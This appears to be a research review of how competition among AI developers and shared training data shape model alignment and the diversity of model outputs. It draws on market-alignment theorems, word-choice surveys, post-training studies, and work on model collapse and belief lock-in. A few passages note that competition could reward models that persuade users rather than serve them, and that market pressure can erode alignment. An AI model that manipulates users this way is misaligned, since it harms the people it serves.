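With anonymous models, the weak condition isn't enough. Collina and colleagues prove this with an abstract example, which we restate here using two farmers who want to know which of 20 crops will sell well. Each farmer gets 1 for planting the right crop, 0.1 for leaving the field empty and 0 for planting a wrong crop. A random guess yields 0.05 on average, so a farmer who knows nothing leaves the field empty.

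Two developers both know which crop is right. The first gets 1/3 if farmer A plants it and 2/3 if farmer B leaves the field empty. The second has the same preferences with the farmers swapped. If neither model provides useful information, both fields stay empty and each developer gets 2/3. If one developer's anonymous model reveals the crop, both farmers use that model and the developer gets 1/3. So both developers withhold the information, and each farmer gets 0.1 instead of 1.

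With personalised models, the first developer can gain by telling only farmer A, and the second by telling only farmer B. Both farmers then plant the right crop, and each developer gets a payoff of 1/3, half of what it got when both developers kept quiet.

The anonymous market has another equilibrium in which both models reveal the crop, because neither developer can keep the farmers ignorant by withholding it if the other model reveals it. But both developers do better when neither model reveals it.

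To rule out the bad outcome, Collina and colleagues introduce strong market alignment. Each developer's utility must now be approximately a non-negative combination of the users' own utilities, and every user must matter to at least one developer. A developer may care far more about some users than others, but it can't want any of them to do badly. They also assume that one way of responding is best for all users at once, such as telling them everything the model knows. A user's loss is then at most

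2ε / λ

where λ is the largest weight that any of these developers puts on her. If ε is 0.01, a user with a weight of 0.5 loses at most 0.04. A user with a weight of 0.02 could lose 1, the whole scale, so the guarantee is worth nothing to her. Small groups that no developer cares much about are therefore the least protected.

Different aims matter less under this stronger condition. A single developer that met the condition exactly and cared at least a little about everyone would reveal everything it knew, even without rivals. Having several developers helps mainly when each neglects a different group.

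If no single way of responding suits everyone, an anonymous model can use its first message to ask users who they are and then tailor its answers. Collina and colleagues prove a guarantee for this case too, but it is weaker if users lose much by giving up one round of conversation.

New users can also undo a good outcome when models are anonymous. In one example, a developer tells its only user the truth, and her utility is 1. A second user then arrives, whom the developer wants to keep ignorant, so the model stops giving useful answers and the first user's utility falls to 2/3. With personalised models, the original users keep their guarantees.

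### Do current models meet the condition?

In the first paper, Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini judge 1,000 moral scenarios using one prompt, which stood in for a person, and then using 100 rewordings of that prompt, which stood in for imperfectly aligned models. The best non-negative combination of the rewordings had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single rewording. When they used films and people's average ratings instead, the reduction was about 75%.

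A combination should usually fit better than a single version, because each single version is one of the possible combinations, so the size of the gain matters more than whether there is one. For films, the plain average of all the versions did worse than the best single version. This suggests that the versions' errors were not independent, since independent errors would have tended to cancel out in the average. The 100 versions were variations on a prompt, so these tests provide little evidence about how much models from rival developers differ.

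A test with nine language models and American opinion surveys is closer to a real market. The best combination of the models' answers matched individual people's answers better than any single model did. In the second paper, Collina and colleagues repeated this for demographic groups. Among political groups, people who called themselves very conservative were the hardest to match. Depending on how people were grouped, the error for the hardest group was 5% to 20% above the average.

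Strong market alignment was harder to satisfy. With one model, the factor 1/λ for the worst-covered political group ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000, depending on the model. Adding one or two models reduced it by orders of magnitude. For religious groups, the factor settled only after four or five models were included, and matching Mormon and Jewish respondents depended heavily on particular models. So a few models can together cover many groups, but a small group may be covered much less well if a particular model disappears.

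These tests measure the average error, while the theorems depend on the worst error over all possible choices and situations. The tests also treat a model's survey answers as its developer's aims. A developer whose model gives conservative answers may still care only about subscriptions, and the tests can't detect that.

### Equilibrium, commitment and careful users

There is little reason to expect real developers to reach an equilibrium. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) cites a proof that, in a related game with several advisers, even finding one adviser's best response to the others is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known and one probably doesn't exist. Collina and colleagues did compute equilibria in small simulated markets with up to six developers. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and often better. In most cases, much of the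 improvement came from adding a second developer. But a real model answers far too many kinds of question for anyone to compute an equilibrium in the same way.

The assumption that developers commit to a model fits current practice better, because retraining is slow and expensive. But developers can also change a model's instructions after release, and some assistants adapt as they store more information about a user. If a model can change after a user has chosen it, she learns less from testing it about how it will treat her. Collina and colleagues accept that analyses without this assumption may become more relevant as AI agents change over time.

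The most doubtful assumption is that users learn how every model behaves and then make the best possible use of them. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) notes that people often follow AI advice. Someone who takes her assistant's first suggestion gives no developer a reason to offer a better one. Competition could even do harm if people choose the model that persuades them rather than the one that serves them best. *Moloch's Bargain* (El, 2025) reports that market pressure to win audiences can systematically erode models' alignment.

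Collina and colleagues do have a guarantee for less careful users, who honestly report their beliefs during the conversation and usually, but not always, choose the better option. But it is extremely weak for conversations of realistic length. Even if the developers' aims combine perfectly and the user has only two options, the theorem guarantees a loss below 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, only after roughly 10²² rounds of conversation. Real conversations may reach that level much sooner than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

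Careless users may be especially vulnerable when models are personalised. A developer that improves an anonymous model's answers to keep demanding users improves them for everyone, but a personalised model could give good answers to people who compare alternatives and worse ones to people who don't. The proof also relies on a rival making a better offer, which a rival without the user's stored history may be unable to do.

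### Well served but alike

Even if all the assumptions hold and every user gets the best possible outcome, the models may be identical. In the example with the reader, both developers can end up recommending the balanced book. In the version where the user picks one model, Collina and colleagues point out that any equilibrium remains an equilibrium if all the other developers copy the model she picked. A hundred developers who care only about accuracy also give identical recommendations, but theirs are bad for the reader. So researchers who find that rival models give similar answers can't tell from this alone whether the developers have the same aims or competition has pushed developers with different aims towards what users want.

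If users have different values, serving each of them well can preserve variety in what they do. Suppose a third of readers have the values (5, 1), a third (1, 1) and a third (1, 5). The scholarly book is best for the first group, the balanced one for the second and the entertaining one for the third. With personalised models and the same two developers, each group gets its best book, and the effective number of books in use is 3.

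Suppose everyone gradually comes to care equally about accuracy and enjoyment. They all end up reading the balanced book, and the effective number of books falls to 1. The guarantee holds throughout, because each reader still gets exactly what she wants. Collina and colleagues take people's values as given.

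## Why do rival developers' models end up alike?

Rival developers could end up with similar models because they train on much of the same text, learn from each other's models or aim for the same scores. The best way to make models more varied depends on which of these causes matters most. For example, giving each developer its own raters could help a lot if preference training determines which answers models give most often, but it may change little if those answers come from the web.

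### "Pick a word"

*The One-Word Census* measures similarity by asking models for single words, such as the name of a tree or a painter, and counting exact matches between their answers. This avoids the dispute over embeddings. The first version covered 44 models and 31 prompts. The latest, from October 2026, covers 105 models and 96 prompts, with eight attempts at each.

The models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time when told only to pick a word. They answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree and "hammer" 95% of the time when asked for a tool. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses.

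People's answers vary more than models' do. The census compares models with American students from a study around 2004, using 20 categories that both answered. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. Only 31% of students named "oak" as their first tree. For fruit, 14% of students named "orange" first, compared with 3 of 828 model answers. The students were listing as many examples as they could, so the tasks weren't identical.

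The census also scores how unusual each model is by averaging

surprisal = −log₂ p

where *p* is roughly the share of the other models' answers that match. An answer that half of the others give scores 1 bit, and one that a quarter give scores 2. Most models from large companies score between 1 and 2.

### Learning from the same text

If writers on the public web often call time a river, every model trained on their text can learn the association. Researchers test this by studying base models, which have finished pre-training but not post-training.

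Base models, which continue a text instead of following instructions, already favour certain metaphors, and rival developers' models share some of them. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* examines how base models from Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, complete sentences such as "time is". With little context, the completions ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When the text began like a chatbot's cheerful reply, Meta's Llama 3.1 completed the sentence with a river 87% of the time, while the institute's OLMo 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 used a thief 85% and 76% of the time. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, but their most common comparisons for nostalgia differed (a time machine, a blanket and a ghost).

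The census found something similar in four base models. For each category, it compared the probabilities they gave to about six of the most popular answers among the 105 models. The base models gave the most popular answer the highest probability in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

Word frequency alone doesn't explain these favourites. "Potato" is more common in English than "carrot", but 92% of the vegetables the models named were carrots. "Serendipity" is only the 113th most common in English of the 122 words that models picked. A better predictor might be how often people write a word in reply to such a request, but the census didn't measure that.

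These studies also don't show how much the developers' training text overlaps, since the leading companies keep theirs private. Recent web text also contains many chatbot answers, so a base model may have picked up some of its favourites from earlier chatbots. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* raises a similar possibility for Qwen3, which needed less prompting than the others to settle on a favourite.

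### Learning to answer as an assistant

A base model can continue a text in the manner of many writers. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, which teaches the model to answer as one assistant and may leave it with one set of preferences.

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) tested this on 15 random choices, such as picking a digit or rolling a die. They started each task with 100 different openings, some playful and some formal. A base model might favour 7 after one opening and 1 after another. After fine-tuning, the model had nearly the same preferences whatever the opening, and these resembled the base model's preferences after one of the openings.

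The researchers also found that preferences from one family's base model could match those another family had after fine-tuning. This suggests that rival developers' models may end up giving the same answers. But the researchers looked for the match after seeing the second family's final preferences, and the Allen Institute had fine-tuned both families with related methods.

*Is Convergence Inevitable?* tried to change a model's favourite metaphors by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on about 1,000 examples and adding one metaphor for each of five topics. When the added metaphor used the model's existing favourite comparison, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of its answers, but when it used the sixth favourite, the share was between 1% and 12%. A single example comparing time to a sandwich had no effect.

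Their conclusion that fine-tuning amplifies favourites but doesn't introduce them is too strong, because the model did learn the sandwich example when they repeated it five to seven times. "Serendipity" may be another exception. In the census, OLMo 3.1's base model never produced it in 199 attempts to pick a word, but the fine-tuned model produced it 14% of the time.

The word "serendipity" appeared in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. A language model had written some of these, in which an imaginary tool for choosing random words returned "serendipity" most often. One model's preference for the word may have passed to another this way. But by the end of post-training, OLMo 3.1 chose the word only 2% of the time, so this doesn't explain why so many finished models choose it.

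### Learning what raters prefer

Preference training comes next. Developers reward answers that score well, while a penalty keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version. In the standard theory, the model that best balances the two gives each answer with

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose two developers' models compare time to either a river or weaving. The first model chooses the river 60% of the time and the second 40%, so they agree 48% of the time. Both developers then use scores that rate the river 0.1 higher than weaving, with β set at 0.05. This multiplies each model's odds of choosing the river by exp(2), or about 7.4. The models now choose it 92% and 83% of the time, and agree 78% of the time.

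If the second developer's scores favoured weaving by the same margin, its model would use the river only 8% of the time, and the two models would use the same metaphor 15% of the time. The basic argument for proxy heterogeneity is that both models become narrower either way, but someone who tries both will probably see both metaphors if the developers' scores favour different ones.

Developers that rely on the same AI judge may end up with similar scoring systems. For one version of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute used preference judgments from OpenAI's GPT models. The leading companies keep their scoring systems private, so outsiders can't check how similar those systems are.

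### When do models lose their variety?

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, blames direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, for making a model's answers more alike. He sampled ten answers to each question in a factual set and counted how often all ten were alike. For Zephyr, which is built on Mistral's 7B model, they were alike on 0% of questions before post-training, 1.5% after fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. For Tülu 3, the figure was only 0.5% even after preference training, so DPO doesn't always have this effect.

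Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) argue in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the training data determine when variety disappears. They compared versions of Olmo 3 trained from the same base model. Think was trained to reason step by step, Instruct was trained to answer directly, and RL-Zero skipped the first two stages of post-training. They measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of 16 answers to the same prompt. The table shows each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

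| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct aren't fully separate cases, because Instruct's training started from the fine-tuned Think model. The broader examples used to train Instruct restored some of the variety that Think had lost. Still, the same method clearly had different effects on different models.

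Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different things. Liu counted only questions on which all ten answers were alike, so his measure would not detect a fall from eight kinds of answer to two. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* is mainly about where a model's most common answer comes from. A base model can rank "oak" first, then give it regularly after fine-tuning and even more often after preference training.

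A model can also lose variety without becoming more like its rivals. The census tests for growing similarity more directly by comparing models at each stage of training with the 105 finished models. In the larger OLMo model, the share of answers that matched the overall favourite rose from 23% to 54% during fine-tuning, then to 57% by the end of training. Fine-tuning also produced the largest increase in a smaller OLMo model and in Tülu 3. Part of that increase comes from the model learning to answer the question at all, so these figures overstate how much its preferences changed.

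Most of this evidence comes from the Allen Institute's models, because the institute publishes versions from each stage. Larger companies may use quite different data.

Losing some variety also doesn't hurt users. When Karouzos and colleagues had an AI judge compare stories, it chose those from the finished Think and Instruct models over the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the effective number of distinct stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

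How companies run their models also matters. For 25 models in the census that let users turn reasoning off, the average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the usual settings and 2.10 bits without reasoning. Reasoning may make a model more conventional by default but help it to be different on request, since reasoning models in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment were generally better at diverging when rewarded for it.

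### Learning from a rival's answers

Developers often train a model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. It is cheaper than paying people to write millions of examples, but the new model may pick up the other model's tendency to give certain answers along with its skills. Two developers that distil from the same model could end up with similar models even if they never copy each other.

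Olmo 3 learned from several other developers' models. Its Think version trained on about 2.3 million examples written by DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and its Instruct version's examples included answers from OpenAI's models. Think's answers became much less varied in fine-tuning, and on a set of prompts about contested values their variety fell by 78%. Karouzos and colleagues suggest this happened because Think learned from only two models, but they didn't test whether Olmo's answers had become more like those of the models it learned from.

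Distillation doesn't always produce a conventional model. DeepSeek trained V3-0324 partly on answers from its reasoning model, R1, and V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the census's 96 categories. The later V3.2 descends from the same base model and also has AI-written reasoning in its training history. But it gave the same answer all eight times in only 7 categories, and its most common answer differed from V3-0324's in 40. So the rest of a model's training can matter a great deal.

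Distillation is difficult to detect from outside. A shared rare answer is stronger evidence of it than a common one such as "oak", which two models may have learned independently. The census found that models from the same family share more rare answers than their general tendencies predict. But when it tested all 5,460 pairs of models separately, no pair stood out, because each shared too few rare answers. The same test would probably miss one company copying another.

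### Competing on the same leaderboard

Developers also compete for rank on public leaderboards. On LM Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, so every developer can see what the same voters reward. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* models this as a game in which each developer divides its investment among abilities such as coding and writing. Its payoff is

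payoff = average over rivals of Σₖ wₖ × (chance of beating the rival at k) − cost

where *wₖ* is the leaderboard's weight on ability *k*.

If all developers turn investment into ability in the same way, there is an equilibrium in which they build models with identical strengths. If one of two developers is four times as effective at coding and the other is four times as effective at writing, each may specialise. But developers with different talents can still build similar models. In one example, two developers have very different production methods, but one ability carries 65% of the leaderboard's weight. Both invest only in improving that ability, and their models end up with almost the same profile.

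The study also examined LM Arena ratings for 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth by 66%. Developers still kept some distinct strengths. Google's and Meta's models did relatively well in creative writing and relatively badly in coding, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's showed a different pattern. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer stayed either above or below its expected rating in every quarter. These differences grew at first but have since shrunk.

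Ratings measure how much voters like the answers, not their content. Two models could have very different creative writing ratings even if both compare time to a river. The results also don't show that leaderboards caused the changes, because developers may improve their weakest areas for other reasons.

The paper also reports that use became more varied on OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many companies' models. The effective number of developers there rose 2.7-fold from January 2025 to August 2026. This number is 1/Σpᵢ², where *pᵢ* is each developer's share of the text processed. But OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, and some of its traffic comes from tools that choose a model automatically. Because the shares are based on the amount of text, a program that generates long files also counts for more than many people who ask short questions.

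### What would make the proxies differ?

A developer in another country may have different raters and customers. So far, this seems to make little difference to simple choices. In the census, models from Chinese companies had an average surprisal of 1.59 bits, compared with 1.54 for those from leading American companies.

Models tuned by communities of enthusiasts, or given a distinctive persona by their developers, averaged 2.50 bits. Much of the difference between them and other models came from randomness. When the researcher turned the temperature down to zero, one of these models, WizardLM-2, fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest score of all. Its most likely choice was usually the same as the other models', but it had picked less likely ones more often than they did.

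Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows the opposite pattern. Its favourites were different but consistent, with gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit all eight times. However, GPT-5.6 Terra also named mango every time. Models that avoid the most common answer tend to choose the same runner-up. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. In an earlier version of the census, models asked for an unusual fruit named durian or rambutan 78% of the time. If every developer hired raters who rewarded originality, their models might all learn the same unusual answers. Answers would stay varied only if the developers' raters disagreed about which answers are good.

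Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, asked models from eight families, including Qwen from China, Mistral from France and Apertus from Switzerland, for the best solution to climate change. Post-training made the models mention renewable energy more often and changes to the political or economic system less often. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times higher for large post-trained models than for small base models. If a small base model mentioned it half the time, for example, a large post-trained model would mention it about 98% of the time.

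The statistical analysis estimates a single effect of post-training across all eight model families, so it doesn't show that every family changed in the same way. The models were also asked for a "concrete" solution in one sentence, which may favour answers about technology over answers about social change.

ClimateGPT, a model fine-tuned for questions about climate change, stayed closer to the base models' range of topics. Peter and colleagues conclude that pluralism requires specialised models, but they tested only one. Its answers could differ because of its subject, its age or some other part of its training.

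None of this tests whether a model built for a particular language or culture still gives distinctive answers after post-training. Peter and colleagues didn't report separate results for Apertus, a model trained on many languages. The census used only English prompts, so a Chinese model that outputs "oak" in English might output a different tree in Chinese.

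## What happens when people and models learn from the same pool of text?

Developers train models partly on text that people wrote with the help of earlier models. Burtch's study of Kaggle programs suggests how this could create a feedback loop. After AI coding assistants became common, far more programs used 42 as their random seed. If developers train a new model on those programs, it may learn to use 42 by default and suggest it to even more people.

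This does no harm with a random seed. If the same thing happens to metaphors, explanations or opinions, each round could leave fewer of them in use. A second model might slow the loss by adding different text to the pool, or it might learn from the same text and make no difference.

### How a model's style reaches its users

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, represent a writer's style by how often the writer uses each of a set of words, phrases and sentence structures. The writer has a preferred style *r* but keeps seeing suggestions from a model with style *q*. With each suggestion, they move a little towards a mixture of the two, and they eventually settle at

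settled style = (1 − λ)r + λq

Here λ is how far the writer conforms to the model, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Writers who adapt faster reach the same end point sooner.

Suppose Ana prefers to open 90% of her emails with "Hi" and the rest with "Dear", while Ben prefers "Hi" only 30% of the time. They use the same model, which writes "Hi" 80% of the time, and both have a λ of 0.5. Ana ends up using "Hi" 85% of the time and Ben 55%, so the gap between them halves from 60 percentage points to 30. In general, two people who conform equally to the same model keep 1 − λ of their original difference, whatever the model's style. But the model's style does affect how much each person changes. Ben moves 25 points and Ana only 5, because her preference was already close to the model's style.

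Thejaswi and colleagues don't analyse rival models, but their formula extends easily to two people who use different ones:

difference = (1 − λ)(r₁ − r₂) + λ(q₁ − q₂)

If the two models have the same style, the second term is zero, and Ana and Ben end up exactly as alike as if they shared one model.

A second model with a different style can help preserve differences between people, depending on who uses it. Suppose the second model writes "Hi" only 40% of the time. If Ben uses it and Ana uses the first model, he settles at 35%, and the gap between them is 50 points instead of 30. If they swap models, Ana settles at 65% and Ben at 55%, and the gap is only 10 points. If they both choose at random, the gap averages 30 points, the same as with one model. In this example, the second model keeps Ana and Ben further apart only if they tend to pick the model closer to their own style. People who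 can switch easily might do this, as the groups in Dean and colleagues' markets did, but only if they notice how the models differ.

### Why writers may conform too much

People might have good reasons to write like a model. Thejaswi and colleagues assume that writers gain from sounding clear and polished, lose something when they give up their own style, and gain from standing out. Each writer weighs these effects when choosing λ. But a writer who becomes more conventional also makes it harder for everyone else to stand out, and has no reason to consider this effect.

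Suppose all writers are alike in what they value. Let *b* be the reward for conforming, *c* the cost of abandoning one's own style and θ the value of standing out. If *b* is greater than 2θ, then

λ that writers choose = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

λ that is best for all writers = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c)

With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and θ = 1, writers choose λ = 2/3, although λ = 1/2 would be best for them as a group. The paper measures diversity by the squared distances between styles, which makes styles 2.25 times as diverse at 1/2 as at 2/3. Raghavan found something similar for people who compete for attention with AI-generated work. If nobody values standing out (θ = 0), the two formulas give the same λ, so writers lose nothing by converging.

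These formulas assume that each writer differs from the model in a direction unrelated to everyone else's. Thejaswi and colleagues don't estimate λ for real writers, and they leave out other influences on style, such as colleagues, editors and books. The theory covers only style, so two people could sound alike and still hold different views.

### When the model learns from its users

So far the model's style has stayed fixed. If a developer keeps retraining the model on what its users write, it settles at

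model's style = Σ wᵢ(1 − λᵢ)rᵢ / Σ wᵢ(1 − λᵢ)

where *wᵢ* is writer *i*'s share of the training text. If everyone has the same λ, this is simply the weighted average of their preferred styles. With equal weights, Ana and Ben's model moves from 80% "Hi" to 60%, and they settle at 75% and 45%. The gap is still 30 points. Retraining changes the style that people move towards, but it doesn't bring them any closer together.

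If some people conform more than others, those who conform least have the most influence for each page they contribute. Suppose Ben's λ is 0.9 while Ana's stays at 0.5. The model settles at 80%, much closer to Ana's preference than to Ben's, and Ben ends up at 75%. Influence also depends on *w*, so a group that contributes little to the training text hardly affects the model, even if the model strongly affects the group. In the paper's simulations, 100 writers with different values of λ became more alike at first and then stopped converging. They ended up less diverse with a retrained model than with a fixed one.

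The formula assumes that the model reproduces the average of what it learns, but current models exaggerate common choices, as they did with oaks in *The One-Word Census*. With such a model, Ana and Ben still keep half of their original difference, but both use the rarer greeting less often.

A more important assumption is that people's preferred styles never change. Children learn to write partly by reading, and what they read may already reflect AI suggestions. Suppose each generation prefers the style the previous generation ended up writing in. With a λ of 0.5, the gap of 60 points falls to 30 after one generation, 15 after two, and less than 2 after five. With fixed preferences, it would stay at 30.

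### How rare material disappears

Repeated retraining can also lose material by chance. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, studies simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. In each round, the current model writes a batch of text that replaces some or all of the old text, and the next model learns from the result. If a word makes up a share *p* of the text, the chance that it is missing from a batch of *M* words is

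(1 − p)^M

In a batch of 1,000 words, a word with a share of 1% will almost certainly appear, but one with a share of 0.1% will be missing 37% of the time. If the batch replaces all the old text, the missing word won't be in the next model's training data, so that model can't bring it back.

This can happen even without a preference for common words. A rare word's share rises or falls by chance from one round to the next, but on average it stays the same. A word that has disappeared can't return by chance, though, so the rarest words tend to be lost first. Biologists call this process drift when it happens to genes.

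Keeping some of the old text slows drift. If the new batch replaces only half of the text, the variance of the random changes in a word's share is a quarter as large as when it replaces everything, and a word missing from the batch can survive in the other half. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) reviewed what developers had disclosed about the GPT, Llama and Phi models in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* They concluded that complete replacement is unrealistic because developers reuse old training data and add newly collected text. Earlier studies they cite found that errors don't grow without limit when developers keep the original data.

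Developers also train models on trillions of words, not 1,000, so an ordinary word is very unlikely to vanish by chance. Riis expects models to lose distinctive phrases before words. A model needs several words of context to reproduce such a phrase. If that context becomes too rare, the model relies on a shorter one and produces something more generic.

Filtering can do more damage than drift, but it can also prevent damage. Suppose each round of training and publishing halves the odds of an explanation that starts with a 10% share. After ten rounds its share is about 0.01%, however much text the models write. Riis proves that if models' text enters the record unfiltered, the record loses any structure that a model can't reproduce from a few words of context. If people instead publish selectively, rewarding quality, correctness or novelty in ways that require deeper structure, some of that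 structure survives.

The effect of a filter depends on what it selects for. In a test on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, Riis used a filter that favoured text the model could easily continue. The model kept more of its longer contexts, but its text became more repetitive. A filter can also remove things that later readers need. For example, if mathematicians publish only finished proofs, neither people nor models can learn from the failed attempts.

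### Do several models lose less than one?

Hodel and West tested whether a group of models degrades less than a single model when trained on its own output. They divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its share. Each copy then wrote continuations of the passages in its share. The researchers pooled and shuffled the continuations, divided them equally among the copies and retrained each copy on its new share. They repeated this for ten rounds and measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text they had not trained on.

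A single model did best at first, because it learned from all the real text, but then it got much worse. When there were 16 models, each had too little text to do well in the first round, but they improved later. Averaged over ten rounds, using four models gave the best results for both OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's OPT-125M.

In the first version of their paper, Hodel and West concluded that diversity helps only up to an optimal level. Their latest version shows that this level depends on the number of rounds and the size of the models. A single OPT-125M model was best over three rounds or fewer, and the best number of models was still rising when they extended the test to 20 rounds. With a larger OPT model, 16 models, the most they tested, were best over ten rounds. Four was the best number for small models after ten rounds, but that is little evidence of how many rival developers would be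 enough.

Hodel and West suggest that a model learns little from text it wrote itself, because that text matches what it already predicts. Another model's text may contain something the first model has lost. Dividing the text also has each model train on less AI-written material per round, which limits the damage once that material has become poor. They ran further tests and concluded that the amount of data can't explain the results by itself, but they still present their explanation as a hypothesis.

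Some of their additional tests are more informative about rival developers. Adding similar models did not prevent the decline. A GPT-2 model and an OPT model together did better than two models from the same family, and groups in which each extra model brought previously unused text did better throughout. These results fit the formula for Ana and Ben, in which a second model matters only if it differs from the first.

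Replacing 10% of the AI-written text with real text in every round helped the single model most and reduced the advantage of having several, but the best number of models still rose with the number of rounds.

In the main experiment, the models differed only because they learned from different random samples of Wikipedia. They differed much less than a model trained on Welsh newspapers would from one trained on medical journals. The models also continued passages of real text in every round, which probably kept their output closer to human writing. The test scores models on how well they predict Wikipedia, so it doesn't measure whether they preserved ideas that Wikipedia leaves out.

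### Exchange makes models more alike

If models learn from each other's output, they may also lose the differences that made the exchange useful. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, study models that each have their own real data and also train on data generated by the others. They measure diversity as the variance between the models' average outputs. If the exchange between each pair of models is equal in both directions, and every model fits its training data perfectly, then

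final diversity ≤ diversity of the real data / (1 + sμ)²

Here *s* is the amount of AI-generated data each model uses per unit of real data, and μ measures how tightly the network connects the models. If the network splits into groups that never exchange data, μ is 0.

If all the models draw equally on one shared pool of AI-generated data, μ is 1. When they use as much real data as AI-generated data, *s* is 1 and at most a quarter of the variance remains, so the differences between the models halve. If only a tenth of their data is real, *s* is 9 and the differences shrink to a tenth. These figures are the same however many models share the pool. But if there are two models, and each takes only 10% of its AI-generated data from the other and the rest from itself, μ is 0.2. With *s* at 1, they keep about 83% of their difference.

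These figures measure how much of the original difference survives, so little diversity may remain even when the figures are high if the models had similar real data to begin with. Vu and colleagues found that many early language models trained on the same sources, including Common Crawl (a large public collection of web pages) and Wikipedia. A developer's private data can matter more in this situation because it may be the main difference between its model's training data and that of other models.

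Wei and colleagues also ran an experiment with four image generators and small photographs in ten categories. One generator had real photographs from every category. Of the other three, one had only cats and deer, one had only dogs and frogs, and one had only horses, ships and trucks. In each round, the generators produced new images and trained on a mixture of real and generated ones. They generally became alike faster when they trained on more generated images and when the exchange between them was denser.

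Measured diversity didn't fall with the share of generated images, though, when each generator trained only on its own images and its own real photographs. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the models becoming unstable. A generator that produces distorted horses may differ greatly from one that produces distorted frogs, but having both doesn't give people a useful choice. The researchers ran each version of this experiment only once because it was expensive.

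Language models can improve by training on each other's output, but this can also make them more alike. Vu and colleagues found that models trained this way picked up concepts missing from their own data, while their performance on shared tasks became more similar. For example, if one model learns Welsh proverbs from another's output, its users benefit but have less reason to try the other model.

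### Counting the same opinion twice

People and models can pass beliefs back and forth as well as words. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of people trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy observations and also consults a language model, which learns from everyone's beliefs. When someone hears their own opinion back from the model, they treat it as independent evidence and become more confident. The model learns from this increased confidence and passes it on to everyone.

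Whether this gets out of hand depends on how many people there are and how much they and the model trust each other. The group becomes permanently confident in a false answer if

N × a × b > 1

where *N* is the number of people, *a* is how much weight the model gives to each person's belief, and *b* is how much weight each person gives to the model's. With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to be slightly above 0.1. People keep making new observations, but these add confidence at a steady rate, while the double-counting makes confidence grow exponentially. The observations soon count for almost nothing.

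Qiu and colleagues analyze this for one model, but their general theorem also covers several. Suppose there are 100 people and both weights, *a* and *b*, are 0.2. With one model, *N* × *a* × *b* is 4, so the group locks in a false belief. If ten models each serve ten people and learn only from them, the figure for each group is 0.4, and everyone eventually finds the truth. But if all ten models learn from everyone, and each person gives every model a weight of 0.2, the figure is 40. The loop is much stronger than with one model because people treat ten repetitions of the same opinions as ten independent sources. If people instead split their original weight of 0.2 among the ten models, the figure is 4 again.

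The theory's weakest assumption is that nobody ever realises where the model's opinion came from. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people also check facts, and that models can learn from sources other than their users. People may also give the model's opinion less weight if they know it summarises the views of a large crowd.

To see how this might work with opinions expressed in ordinary language, the researchers ran simulations in which 100 AI agents played people and another played an authority that could see everyone's views. The agents discussed four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Their views converged near one end of the scale on all four topics. But the researchers instructed the agents to consult the authority, told them how much to trust it, and gave them no new evidence. All the agents also ran on the same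 model, GPT-4.1 Nano, so they may have reached agreement more easily than people would. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* that a personal assistant could create a different kind of lock-in by holding users to values they used to have.

### What chatbot users wrote after new versions

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models. They analysed about 838,000 conversations with 167,000 users over a year. They used a language model to pick out the concepts in the conversations, then arranged these in a tree with related concepts on nearby branches. They counted users' messages as diverse if two randomly chosen concepts tended to be far apart in the tree. Their main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics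 or religion.

They expected diversity to decline faster after the website switched to a new version of a model, since OpenAI would have trained that version on more recent human data. In the main analysis, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could study. They then followed the most active 1% of users, allowing for differences between individuals and changes over time. All six versions of this analysis pointed towards less diversity after the switches, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main one wasn't.

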